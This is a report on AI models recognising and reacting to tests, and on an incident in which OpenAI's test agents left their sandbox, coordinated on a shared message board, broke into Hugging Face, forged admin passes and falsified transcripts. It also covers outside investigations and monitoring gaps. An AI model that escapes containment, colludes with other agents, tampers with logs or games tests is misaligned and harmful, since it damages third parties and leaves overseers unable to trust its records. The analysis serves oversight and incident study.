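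These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not whether they consider it unprompted or act on it, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models state that they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. But Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in a talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour.

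In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers published *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compares how models behave in tests and in real use. Few outsiders could make this comparison, because it needs records of real use. The paper covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models studied behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a false description of the purpose moved its score in the opposite direction.

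Even bad behaviour in a test can mislead if the model has misunderstood what the testers want or thinks its actions have no consequences. The rule that tests establish danger more easily than safety is therefore firm for what a model can do but weaker for what it tends to do.

A small experiment from the same month suggests that the newest models may react more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a scenario that tempts a model to cheat, stating that the scenario belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, released that month, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. The researcher calls the finding very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and covered one scenario. The finding may also fit the OpenAI result better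 than it first appears to, because the added line revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

The fall from 34% to 7% would matter a great deal to a tester. Suppose the tester thinks a model is equally likely to have this tendency to cheat or never to cheat, and then sees ten clean runs.

| How often a cheating model cheats in the test | Chance of ten clean runs | Belief that it is a cheating model afterwards |
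|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 7% | 48% | 33% |

Anthropic does publish measurements of test awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it used tools that read the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had influenced what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. This is the same objection as Stein-Perlman's, that the company publishes a number without explaining what it means for safety.

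If awareness of being tested made the model behave perfectly in that 43% of cases, and the other 57% were equally tempting, its rate of misbehaviour without awareness would be roughly 1.75 times the measured rate (1/0.57). An error of that size would be tolerable, but the most tempting scenarios are probably also the ones that look most like tests, so the error could be much larger.

Some evaluators have decided they cannot make the correction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. The refusal was more useful to the public than a report of no misalignment would have been.

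### An OpenAI researcher's case that future tests will reveal little

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher who has worked on AI for over fifteen years, takes this worry much further. The researcher argues that models will read the safety rules and the code they run in, and will know how much freedom they really have. When developers set traps that appear to offer a model new power, the model will recognise them and behave nicely. Companies will also train models to do well on measures of alignment, and those scores will rise as they have on every other benchmark. The researcher concludes that future tests will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave if people could not constrain them, and that today's models may be the most capable ones whose good behaviour counts as evidence.

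This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, though it can seem to make the fear of AI impossible to refute, since good behaviour no longer counts against it. If safe and dangerous models would both pass a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence of either safety or danger. The researcher's pessimism therefore has to rest on what models have already done, and the statement relies mainly on the recent incidents with rogue agents.

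The argument also works only if models are extremely good at recognising tests. Suppose a dangerous model fails to recognise 1% of tests and misbehaves in 30% of those. Its chance of getting through 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving is 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so a clean record would still be strong evidence. The models that Li and colleagues measured were much worse than that at recognising tests, though newer ones are presumably better. A model that was unsure could behave well whenever it suspected a test, but then it would also behave well in much of its real work.

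Testers cannot reproduce a real opportunity to take power from people, because nobody will give a model one to see what happens. A model could behave well in every ordinary situation, including those it believed to be real, and still act differently when given that opportunity. The researcher's argument is hard to answer on this point, and adding ordinary tests would not answer it.

Other researchers are less pessimistic about what tests can still do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, accept that awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests but think current models still allow people to study the problem directly. Several remedies are under discussion:

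- Igor Ivanov, who designs tests of this kind, reports making some that models could not distinguish from real use.
- In Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, the author proposes removing descriptions of specific tests and monitoring methods from the text that models learn from. The post admits that the case for this is still mostly intuition.
- Researchers with access to a model's internals can adjust them so that it acts as if it were in real use. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently under test. Outsiders who can only send a model messages can't use this method.
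- A company can take real conversations and have a new model write the next reply. To see whether outsiders could do the same, OpenAI tried it with about 100,000 public conversations and five of its models, and compared the rates of bad behaviour with its estimates from real use. Older public conversations may not contain the situations in which current models fail.

Checking whether any of these remedies works requires comparing the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, and the companies hold most of the records of that use.

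### What to look for in an evaluation report

A claim that a model has a dangerous ability may need only one well-documented success. A claim that it lacks one, or that it would not misuse it, needs much more, and a reader should check for the following:

1. **The exact model and its safeguards.** The Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI says it tightened the safeguards before launch. A report on one version may not apply to another.
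2. **How hard the testers tried.** If a model failed, the report should give the number of attempts, the time and money allowed for each, and the tools the model had. It should also mention any better score that somebody else has obtained.
3. **A result that would have changed the conclusion.** Ideally the company published it before running the test.
4. **A conclusion about the thing tested.** A high refusal rate does not show that a model lacks an ability, and a model that stays within its permissions when working for honest users may still help a criminal.
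5. **The effect of test awareness.** Li and colleagues want every safety evaluation to report how easily models recognise it as a test. A report on propensity should also compare the runs in which the model noticed with those in which it did not.
6. **A comparison with real use.** OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found. A company that publishes that gap for each new model gives readers some idea of how far to trust its other tests.

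## OpenAI's post-mortem of the Hugging Face intrusion

Zero Energy was a simulation, but in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face. The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Agents left OpenAI's closed environment, reached the internet and collected login credentials that people had exposed there. From 11 to 13 July they used these credentials to break into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release was responsible for most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

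OpenAI (2026) published a short statement about the intrusion on 21 July and added to it on 28 and 29 July. On 5 August, its researchers revealed that the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems weeks before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report of nearly 40 pages and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

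The technical report ends with a table of events timed to the minute. The table and the main text are the closest OpenAI has come to publishing a permission log and a rollback log for the incident. OpenAI chose which entries to include, so the table is only an extract.

### Who had access and what OpenAI undid

These are the main entries from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did or could reach | What OpenAI's staff did |
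|---|---|---|
| Standing arrangement | Many separate runs hold the same login to an internal server that supplies software packages | Issue the shared login so that agents can install software |
| 12 May | One agent leaves a note on the server asking others for a missing file, and a message board grows from it | – |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the server | One team notices an agent's messages and some forbidden internet access |
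| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server and create two administrator accounts | – |
| 27 June | Agents scan the internal network | Responders trace a security alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the server | Take the server offline, revoke the agents' credentials on 5 July and bring a rebuilt server online |
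| 7 July | – | Resume the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 16–17 July | – | Learn that Hugging Face has disclosed an attack; ask it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19 July | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Receive an alert at 12:03; begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
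| 20 July | – | Connect the activity to Hugging Face; end 6 agent-created workloads, disable 311 repositories used for messages and remove 22 agent-created administrator accounts |
| 23 July | – | Report the research model's family shut down |
| 25 July | – | Stop all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | – | Find and shut down a further version from the same family |

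The shared login made a detailed permission log impossible, because the login alone could show that some run had used the server but not which one. It also let the agents create their first message board without breaking into anything. OpenAI had given them permission to write to the server but had not expected them to write to each other.

The report does not identify the team that noticed odd messages in late May, or say whom that team told. It says that the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp that a message board existed or why it mattered. This is hard to reconcile with the entry for 27 June, which says responders had worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages and as a route into the wider network. Both statements can be true only if what the responders learned in June never reached those leaders, or reached them in a form that did not alarm them. The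 summary that most people will have read omits the June alert, but it is blunter in saying that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, where the technical report says "could have".

The rollback of 5 and 6 July was competent but incomplete. Staff preserved the old server's storage before rebuilding the server, blocked the flaw that the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. But agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. OpenAI had restarted the same kind of test with a model that had been in training while the message board and internet access were available, and rebuilding the server could not remove anything the model had learned. A fuller rollback would have restored a version of the model from before May, or at least delayed the tests until somebody understood why the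 agents had behaved this way.

A permission log would also record a forged pass as valid. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the server used to sign administrator passes and could then forge passes that the server accepted. Six days later, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. An inspector who checked only whether each visitor had permission would have found nothing wrong.

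On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If staff had received the alert at once and followed that rule, they would have paused the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

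The agents set off the alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, which the report treats as a separate chain of events from the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI connected the two the next day, when its responders found some Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might not have learned what they had done until Hugging Face traced the attack to OpenAI.

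The clean-up figures are precise, which makes them useful to an inspector, but the event table gives creation times for only three administrator accounts. Two of those were on the server that OpenAI had replaced in early July, so at least 21 of the 22 accounts that staff removed on 20 July have no published creation date. Those dates would show how long the agents had held administrator accounts without anybody noticing.

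### OpenAI's claims beside the entries

In its 21 July statement, OpenAI wrote that its tests run in a "highly isolated environment", and it still calls the environment secure in a heading of its technical report. Those descriptions reflect what OpenAI intended, and OpenAI was right in its 28 July update that ExploitGym gave the models no direct internet access. But the entries show that agents had been getting out through the package server since May, that one team had seen forbidden internet access around then, and that the server remained connected to the internet after the rebuild. By July, the environment was not "highly isolated" in practice, and people inside OpenAI had evidence of this.

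The report shows that the shutdown was not complete by 23 July, although the models "were reported shut down" by then. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it, which suggests that something was still running, though the later order may only have been broader. On 28 July, OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The next day it found another version from the same family. The public statement may have been true of the model it referred to, but OpenAI evidently lacked a complete list of related models, which a company needs before it can say that it has switched a model off. The extra version had received little traffic, so the lapse probably did no harm this time.

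OpenAI's statement about Astra, then unreleased, is narrower than it sounds. On 28 July the company said that no models "planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Nothing in the entries contradicts this. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved but was no longer an upcoming release. According to the technical report, however, the model whose agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's own server on 19 July came from the same family as Astra. OpenAI stresses that it was a distinct model with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

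That distinction may be important, since two models with the same origins can behave quite differently after different post-training. But a reader of the July statement would reasonably have concluded that the incident had no bearing on OpenAI's next product, and the August report shows that a close relative of that product acted similarly against OpenAI itself. Outsiders cannot judge how closely the two models are related without records of which versions came from which, and OpenAI has not published them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) does not help either, because it covers events only up to 13 July.

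OpenAI's claim that the settings it uses for customers cut this behaviour more than 100-fold is the hardest to check. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The summary says the rate "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A later passage in the technical report gives a similar figure for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and calls the experiments preliminary. Neither document gives the original rate, the number of runs or the model tested.

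Those numbers matter because it takes many runs to show a reduction of this size. If a model misbehaves in none of *N* runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*N* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To be confident of a 100-fold reduction when every run is clean, a tester therefore needs roughly:

*N* = 300 / original rate

That is 600 clean runs if the original rate was 50%, and 3,000 if it was 10%. OpenAI could do either number of runs, but readers don't know whether it did.

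Even a true 100-fold reduction might not have prevented the incident. Suppose it brought the rate down from 50% to 0.5%, and OpenAI ran one agent on each of the 898 exercises. If the agents acted independently:

P(at least one attacks an outside system) = 1 − 0.995^898 ≈ 99%

In July, only one agent had to make a discovery for others to use it, because it could post what it found on the message board. The figure also applies to settings that OpenAI deliberately leaves off when measuring the most a model can do. It may reassure Codex customers, but it is of little use in predicting what will happen in the next internal hacking test. It can't be checked against the incident entries, because every run they describe took place without those settings.

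OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before July, it already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them on most of its internal coding agents and on many training runs, but not on these tests. Toner's comment raised the question of what precautions OpenAI had taken against an incident its field expected, and this partly answers it, because OpenAI had built a relevant precaution but didn't use it here.

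This is plausible, but the test is easy to pass. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, so they may pass because they were improved on this same case. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue after receiving one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The new 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than a better monitor does.

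The report also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of circumstances. One of those circumstances was impossible exercises, and here OpenAI's evidence is good. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

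(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The break-in at Hugging Face went unusually far, but the word "outlier" fits it badly because the behaviour that led to it had been going on for two months. Agents got out to the internet in May, June and July, in ordinary training runs as well as in hacking tests. OpenAI found in its own review that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded probing of off-limits systems, and that such probing became more common as the run went on.

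### Hugging Face's own record

OpenAI wrote its account of the break-in after the event and decided what to include. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, draws on logs from machines that OpenAI did not run. It reports an intrusion over a weekend by a swarm of autonomous AI agents, with more than 17,000 recorded events, and says that the company does not know which model was behind them. Hugging Face published the disclosure before it knew whose agents were involved and before OpenAI had an account of the break-in, so it could not have written the disclosure to fit that account.

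Hugging Face published the fuller version, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it recovers about 17,600 actions, sorts them into about 6,280 groups, and quotes commands verbatim with times to the minute. The actions begin at 02:28 on 9 July and end at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access. OpenAI's event table doesn't show how the intrusion ended, so someone who read only that table might think the agents finished what they were doing and left.

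The two records agree well where they overlap. OpenAI's table puts the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, about 58 hours before Hugging Face's last recorded action. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, similarly describes two and a half days inside Hugging Face. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if the records were independent, because OpenAI says it contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. That problem doesn't affect the disclosure of 16 July. The match that led OpenAI to accept responsibility was also hard to fake, because both companies had found the same stolen credentials, outside account and OpenAI server name.

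Hugging Face's logs also offer evidence about what the agents were trying to do. Most of the 17,600 actions failed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers who wrote the timeline. He noticed that when the agent sent destructive commands to Hugging Face's cloud systems, it requested only simulations. That supports OpenAI's claim that the agents did not intend to do damage. Human intruders sometimes rehearse too, so a handful of simulated commands would be weak evidence, but Carreira says the agent did this with every destructive command.

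Logs of this kind show what an agent did but not why. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted Hugging Face's copy of the test answers, but it revised this after reading the transcripts. Most of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, and they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. Evidence from Hugging Face's servers could not have revealed the agents' motive, and only OpenAI had the transcripts that did.

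Hugging Face's account also needed correcting. The company first described access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. OpenAI's table lists database passwords, keys for dozens of outside services, access to the company's messaging system and the four code repositories. Hugging Face was still investigating when it wrote its disclosure, so it may not have been hiding anything, but it too had customers to reassure. It also said that serious alerts will now reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that they did not on the weekend of the attack.

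Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion logs with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the real attack commands in the logs. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Any outside investigator who depends on a company's model to analyse that company's incident could face the same obstacle.

JFrog holds a third set of records. Willison noted in July that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws in the server software. This confirms that the agents had found real and previously unknown weaknesses. JFrog could presumably also confirm that OpenAI reported the first flaw on 6 July, the date given in the technical report.

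### What OpenAI left out

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI on 25 July to release the details of the hack for others to study. Hugging Face published its own timeline on 27 July, and on 28 July OpenAI named the server software and disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on other services. OpenAI may have planned to disclose this anyway, but it is harder for a company to keep its account vague when the victim can publish its own logs.

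The August report is much fuller, and its embarrassing admissions are more believable because they are embarrassing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that it still omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and, unlike Hugging Face's report, contains no code. The instructions would show whether anybody had told the agents to stay inside the test environment. The technical report also quotes only one of the agents' messages, the note of 12 May asking for a missing file, while the summary quotes several, along with some of the agents' reasoning. Some of the summary's quotations come from agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI does not say how many agents refused.

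Someone advised on 27 June that the run could continue, and someone allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. The report does not give the reasons for these decisions, the rules that applied, or who had the authority to overrule them. These omissions matter most for judging OpenAI's conduct, because the published dates cannot show whether a decision was careless or was sensible and turned out badly. A rollback log with names and reasons would show this. OpenAI says that it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it may yet publish some of this information.

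OpenAI's August technical report is vaguer than its July update on some points. The update said that agents had used four outside accounts in the Hugging Face incident, only reading from two of them, and "a few" more in other tests. The technical report describes in detail only one unnamed organisation and an application on Modal, a cloud company. It gives no specifics about the accounts that the agents had only read from, or about the other tests.

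Outsiders have since found activity that the report does not describe. On 17 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) identifies the researcher who found this as Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller and says that OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face after reviewing his findings. The technical report did mention that agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, and it listed several things they did with them on 26 May, but it did not describe any of this as a search for weaknesses. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have found direct evidence that the May activity led to the July attack.

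Two other researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found what they identify as messages from OpenAI's agents on a German programming wiki that anyone can edit. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reports that they found the messages in late August while looking for unauthorised activity by AI agents. tbreak reports that they counted roughly 18,000 posts, in which agents shared answers and ways of getting round restrictions. OpenAI told Reuters before publication that it could not respond properly to a report it had not seen, and denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

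OpenAI's technical report does not mention the wiki, whose edit history may correct an entry in the report's event table. The table describes a write to Hugging Face on 26 May as the earliest confirmed file that agents placed on an outside platform. According to Von Arx and Byrd, agents had already written to the wiki on 24 May, after first trying on 11 May. An edit to a wiki page may not count as a file, but OpenAI's investigators either did not know about it or did not think it belonged in the report.

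## The six-day outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine the break-in: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them on contract. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They had not seen that report before it came out, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover checking its claims. Their 91-page report gives a second account of part of the incident, based on data that OpenAI supplied.

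### What OpenAI allowed

The agreement, reached on 29 July, gave the investigators two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which made six days in all. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models free of charge to analyse the data. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work, and by the last visit it had raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.)

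OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym exercises had encouraged the behaviour. METR had proposed close versions of the first six in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is a fair question but also the one most likely to shift blame from its models to somebody else's test. The answer did shift some blame, because the investigators also attributed the behaviour to impossible exercises, which ExploitGym's designers estimate make up 30–40% of the set.

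Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. They also left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said in July that a thorough investigation should let outsiders run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. METR thought this could take weeks or months, though it also saw value in quicker, narrower inquiries. The August investigation was one of the narrower kind. Its three investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the research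 model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except an outline of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions that the text did not mention. They wrote that it had not. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim quotes from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the rest were paraphrased or omitted.

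These terms were a little better than METR's previous ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before it was published. A right to remove particular facts gives a company less control than a right to approve the whole document. But besides making redactions, OpenAI also commented on the August report, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

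### 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the exercises. About 1,200 of them found and used the message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The transcripts also showed why agents joined. The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive they expressed. It labeled 97 as wanting to learn about the scoring program or get access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Early accounts such as Willison's had said the agents joined to steal the test answers.

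The first explanation was more incomplete than wrong, since most agents had both motives. The correction still matters for preventing a repeat. If the agents had only wanted answers, hiding the answers better might have been enough, but it would not have stopped agents that already had an answer and were preparing for a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* still describes the agents as pursuing "their goal of solving the evaluation tasks", which is only loosely true.

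The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Moral reservations seldom changed what they did, but one agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a fellow agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (tricking a person into giving something away). Yet the agent that vetoed it had earlier found the login credentials that the others used against Hugging Face.

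No agent told a human, though an AI-assisted search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some agents treated the message board as the proper authority to report to. This is discouraging for a company that hopes its agents will report each other, although these agents don't seem to have been given an obvious way to do so.

The investigators also supplied part of the instructions given to the agents, which OpenAI had left out. These told each agent to use one specific flaw in the target software and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. This rules out the defence that OpenAI had invited the agents to win by any means available, but it remains unclear whether anyone had explicitly told them to stay off the internet.

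At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the next day. The investigators think some outside process probably killed the runs, but they do not know what it was. A rollback log ought to have a record of it. If they are right, something at OpenAI stopped most of the attack more than a week before OpenAI's staff knew about it.

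### How much of the activity the records covered

The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to fit the board. Together, the entries made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

Most of the transcripts arrived late. OpenAI first provided about 80 and then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection may have left out relevant transcripts. The investigators had a good way to check, because every message on the board had an author. If they held most of the relevant transcripts, they should be able to find most of the authors in them.

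The investigators drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and found the author for only three of those 15. Because the sample is so small, this result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and found the author for 25%. It put the share at roughly 30% after allowing for authors the search had missed.

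| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of the agents' activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% |

On 3 August, before they had this figure, the investigators sent OpenAI an optional request for much broader data. OpenAI preferred that they proceed with the data they had and describe the gaps, because assembling the rest would take a long time. Their draft of 7 August stated that they appeared to have data on only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed this and invited them back to see a fuller set. OpenAI seems to have made the offer because the published report would otherwise have included this specific shortfall.

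The third visit changed the findings as well as the sample size. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others, and that agents had succeeded in tampering with their own transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have received a much thinner report with at least one serious mistake.

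With the fuller set, they repeated the test on 100 new messages. For 93 of them, they found the exact action that wrote the message. Six more came from agents in the set, or from programs those agents had left running, but the investigators could not locate the action, usually because part of the transcript was missing. They could not trace the last message to anyone. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is a fair summary, since 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' working environments had reset and lost recent history, put the loss at 3–4%, which is consistent with that figure.

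This is a much better check than asking OpenAI whether the data was complete, but it can only find gaps in activity that left a message on that board. OpenAI chose the final set by searching for transcripts that mentioned the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both sets of records. The agents had other ways to communicate, including files on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages the agents had exchanged through the package server. The investigators thought this estimate was about right but did not examine it closely.

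The investigators also had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They found points where an agent had seen the time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and tried to predict them. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates also agreed to within a few minutes with exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. They are accurate enough to establish which agent led and which followed in most cases, but are less reliable near the beginning and end of a transcript, where clock readings were scarce.

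### Transcripts that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the falsified entries that the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, and the investigators found no sign that any agent had rewritten its earlier history. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the scoring program and showed little interest in fooling people. But a falsified record misleads a human reader even if it was meant for a program, and a search would be likely to miss a skilful falsification. The investigators think the true share is somewhat higher than 7%.

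A log is weaker evidence if the system it monitors can write to it. Suppose that an honest transcript would reveal a certain kind of misconduct 95% of the time. A clean transcript then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, and it lowers a 50% suspicion to about 5%. Now suppose the agent can remove the evidence half the time:

P(clean transcript, if the agent misbehaved) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

The same clean transcript now lowers the suspicion only to 34%. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that these agents could hide their misconduct half the time. Incriminating entries lose little of their value as evidence, because an agent has little reason to forge evidence against itself. The transcripts are therefore good evidence that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, but much weaker evidence that they did nothing worse.

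The message board had a similar weakness, because anyone on it could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, which shows that they had noticed the problem too. The investigators matched messages to transcripts, which persuaded them that a name usually belonged to one agent.

The investigators were less able to check for deletions. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of some of the systems it ran on. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but only in transcripts that ended by 13 July. They had none from 19 July, when deletion would have been much easier. They think it unlikely that anyone altered the board significantly, partly because the agents had little reason to. This is probably right, but it relies on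 a judgement about motive. Tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later change, would have let them check directly.

Records outside the agents' reach help check the transcripts. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding that day that their stolen credentials no longer worked. An agent that falsified its transcript at OpenAI would also have had to falsify Hugging Face's logs to make the two records agree.

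### Using an AI model that took part in the attack

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, the whole set would contain about two billion words, and one person reading at an ordinary speed for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read it. The investigators had six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading and checked a small part of the agents' findings by hand.

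The investigators report that the AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, and they expect the report still contains other errors.

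GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this work, and had itself accounted for about 5% of the activity under investigation. Its output tended to reflect the intruders' point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code, labelled as routine diagnostics, to a private Hugging Face project. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the board.

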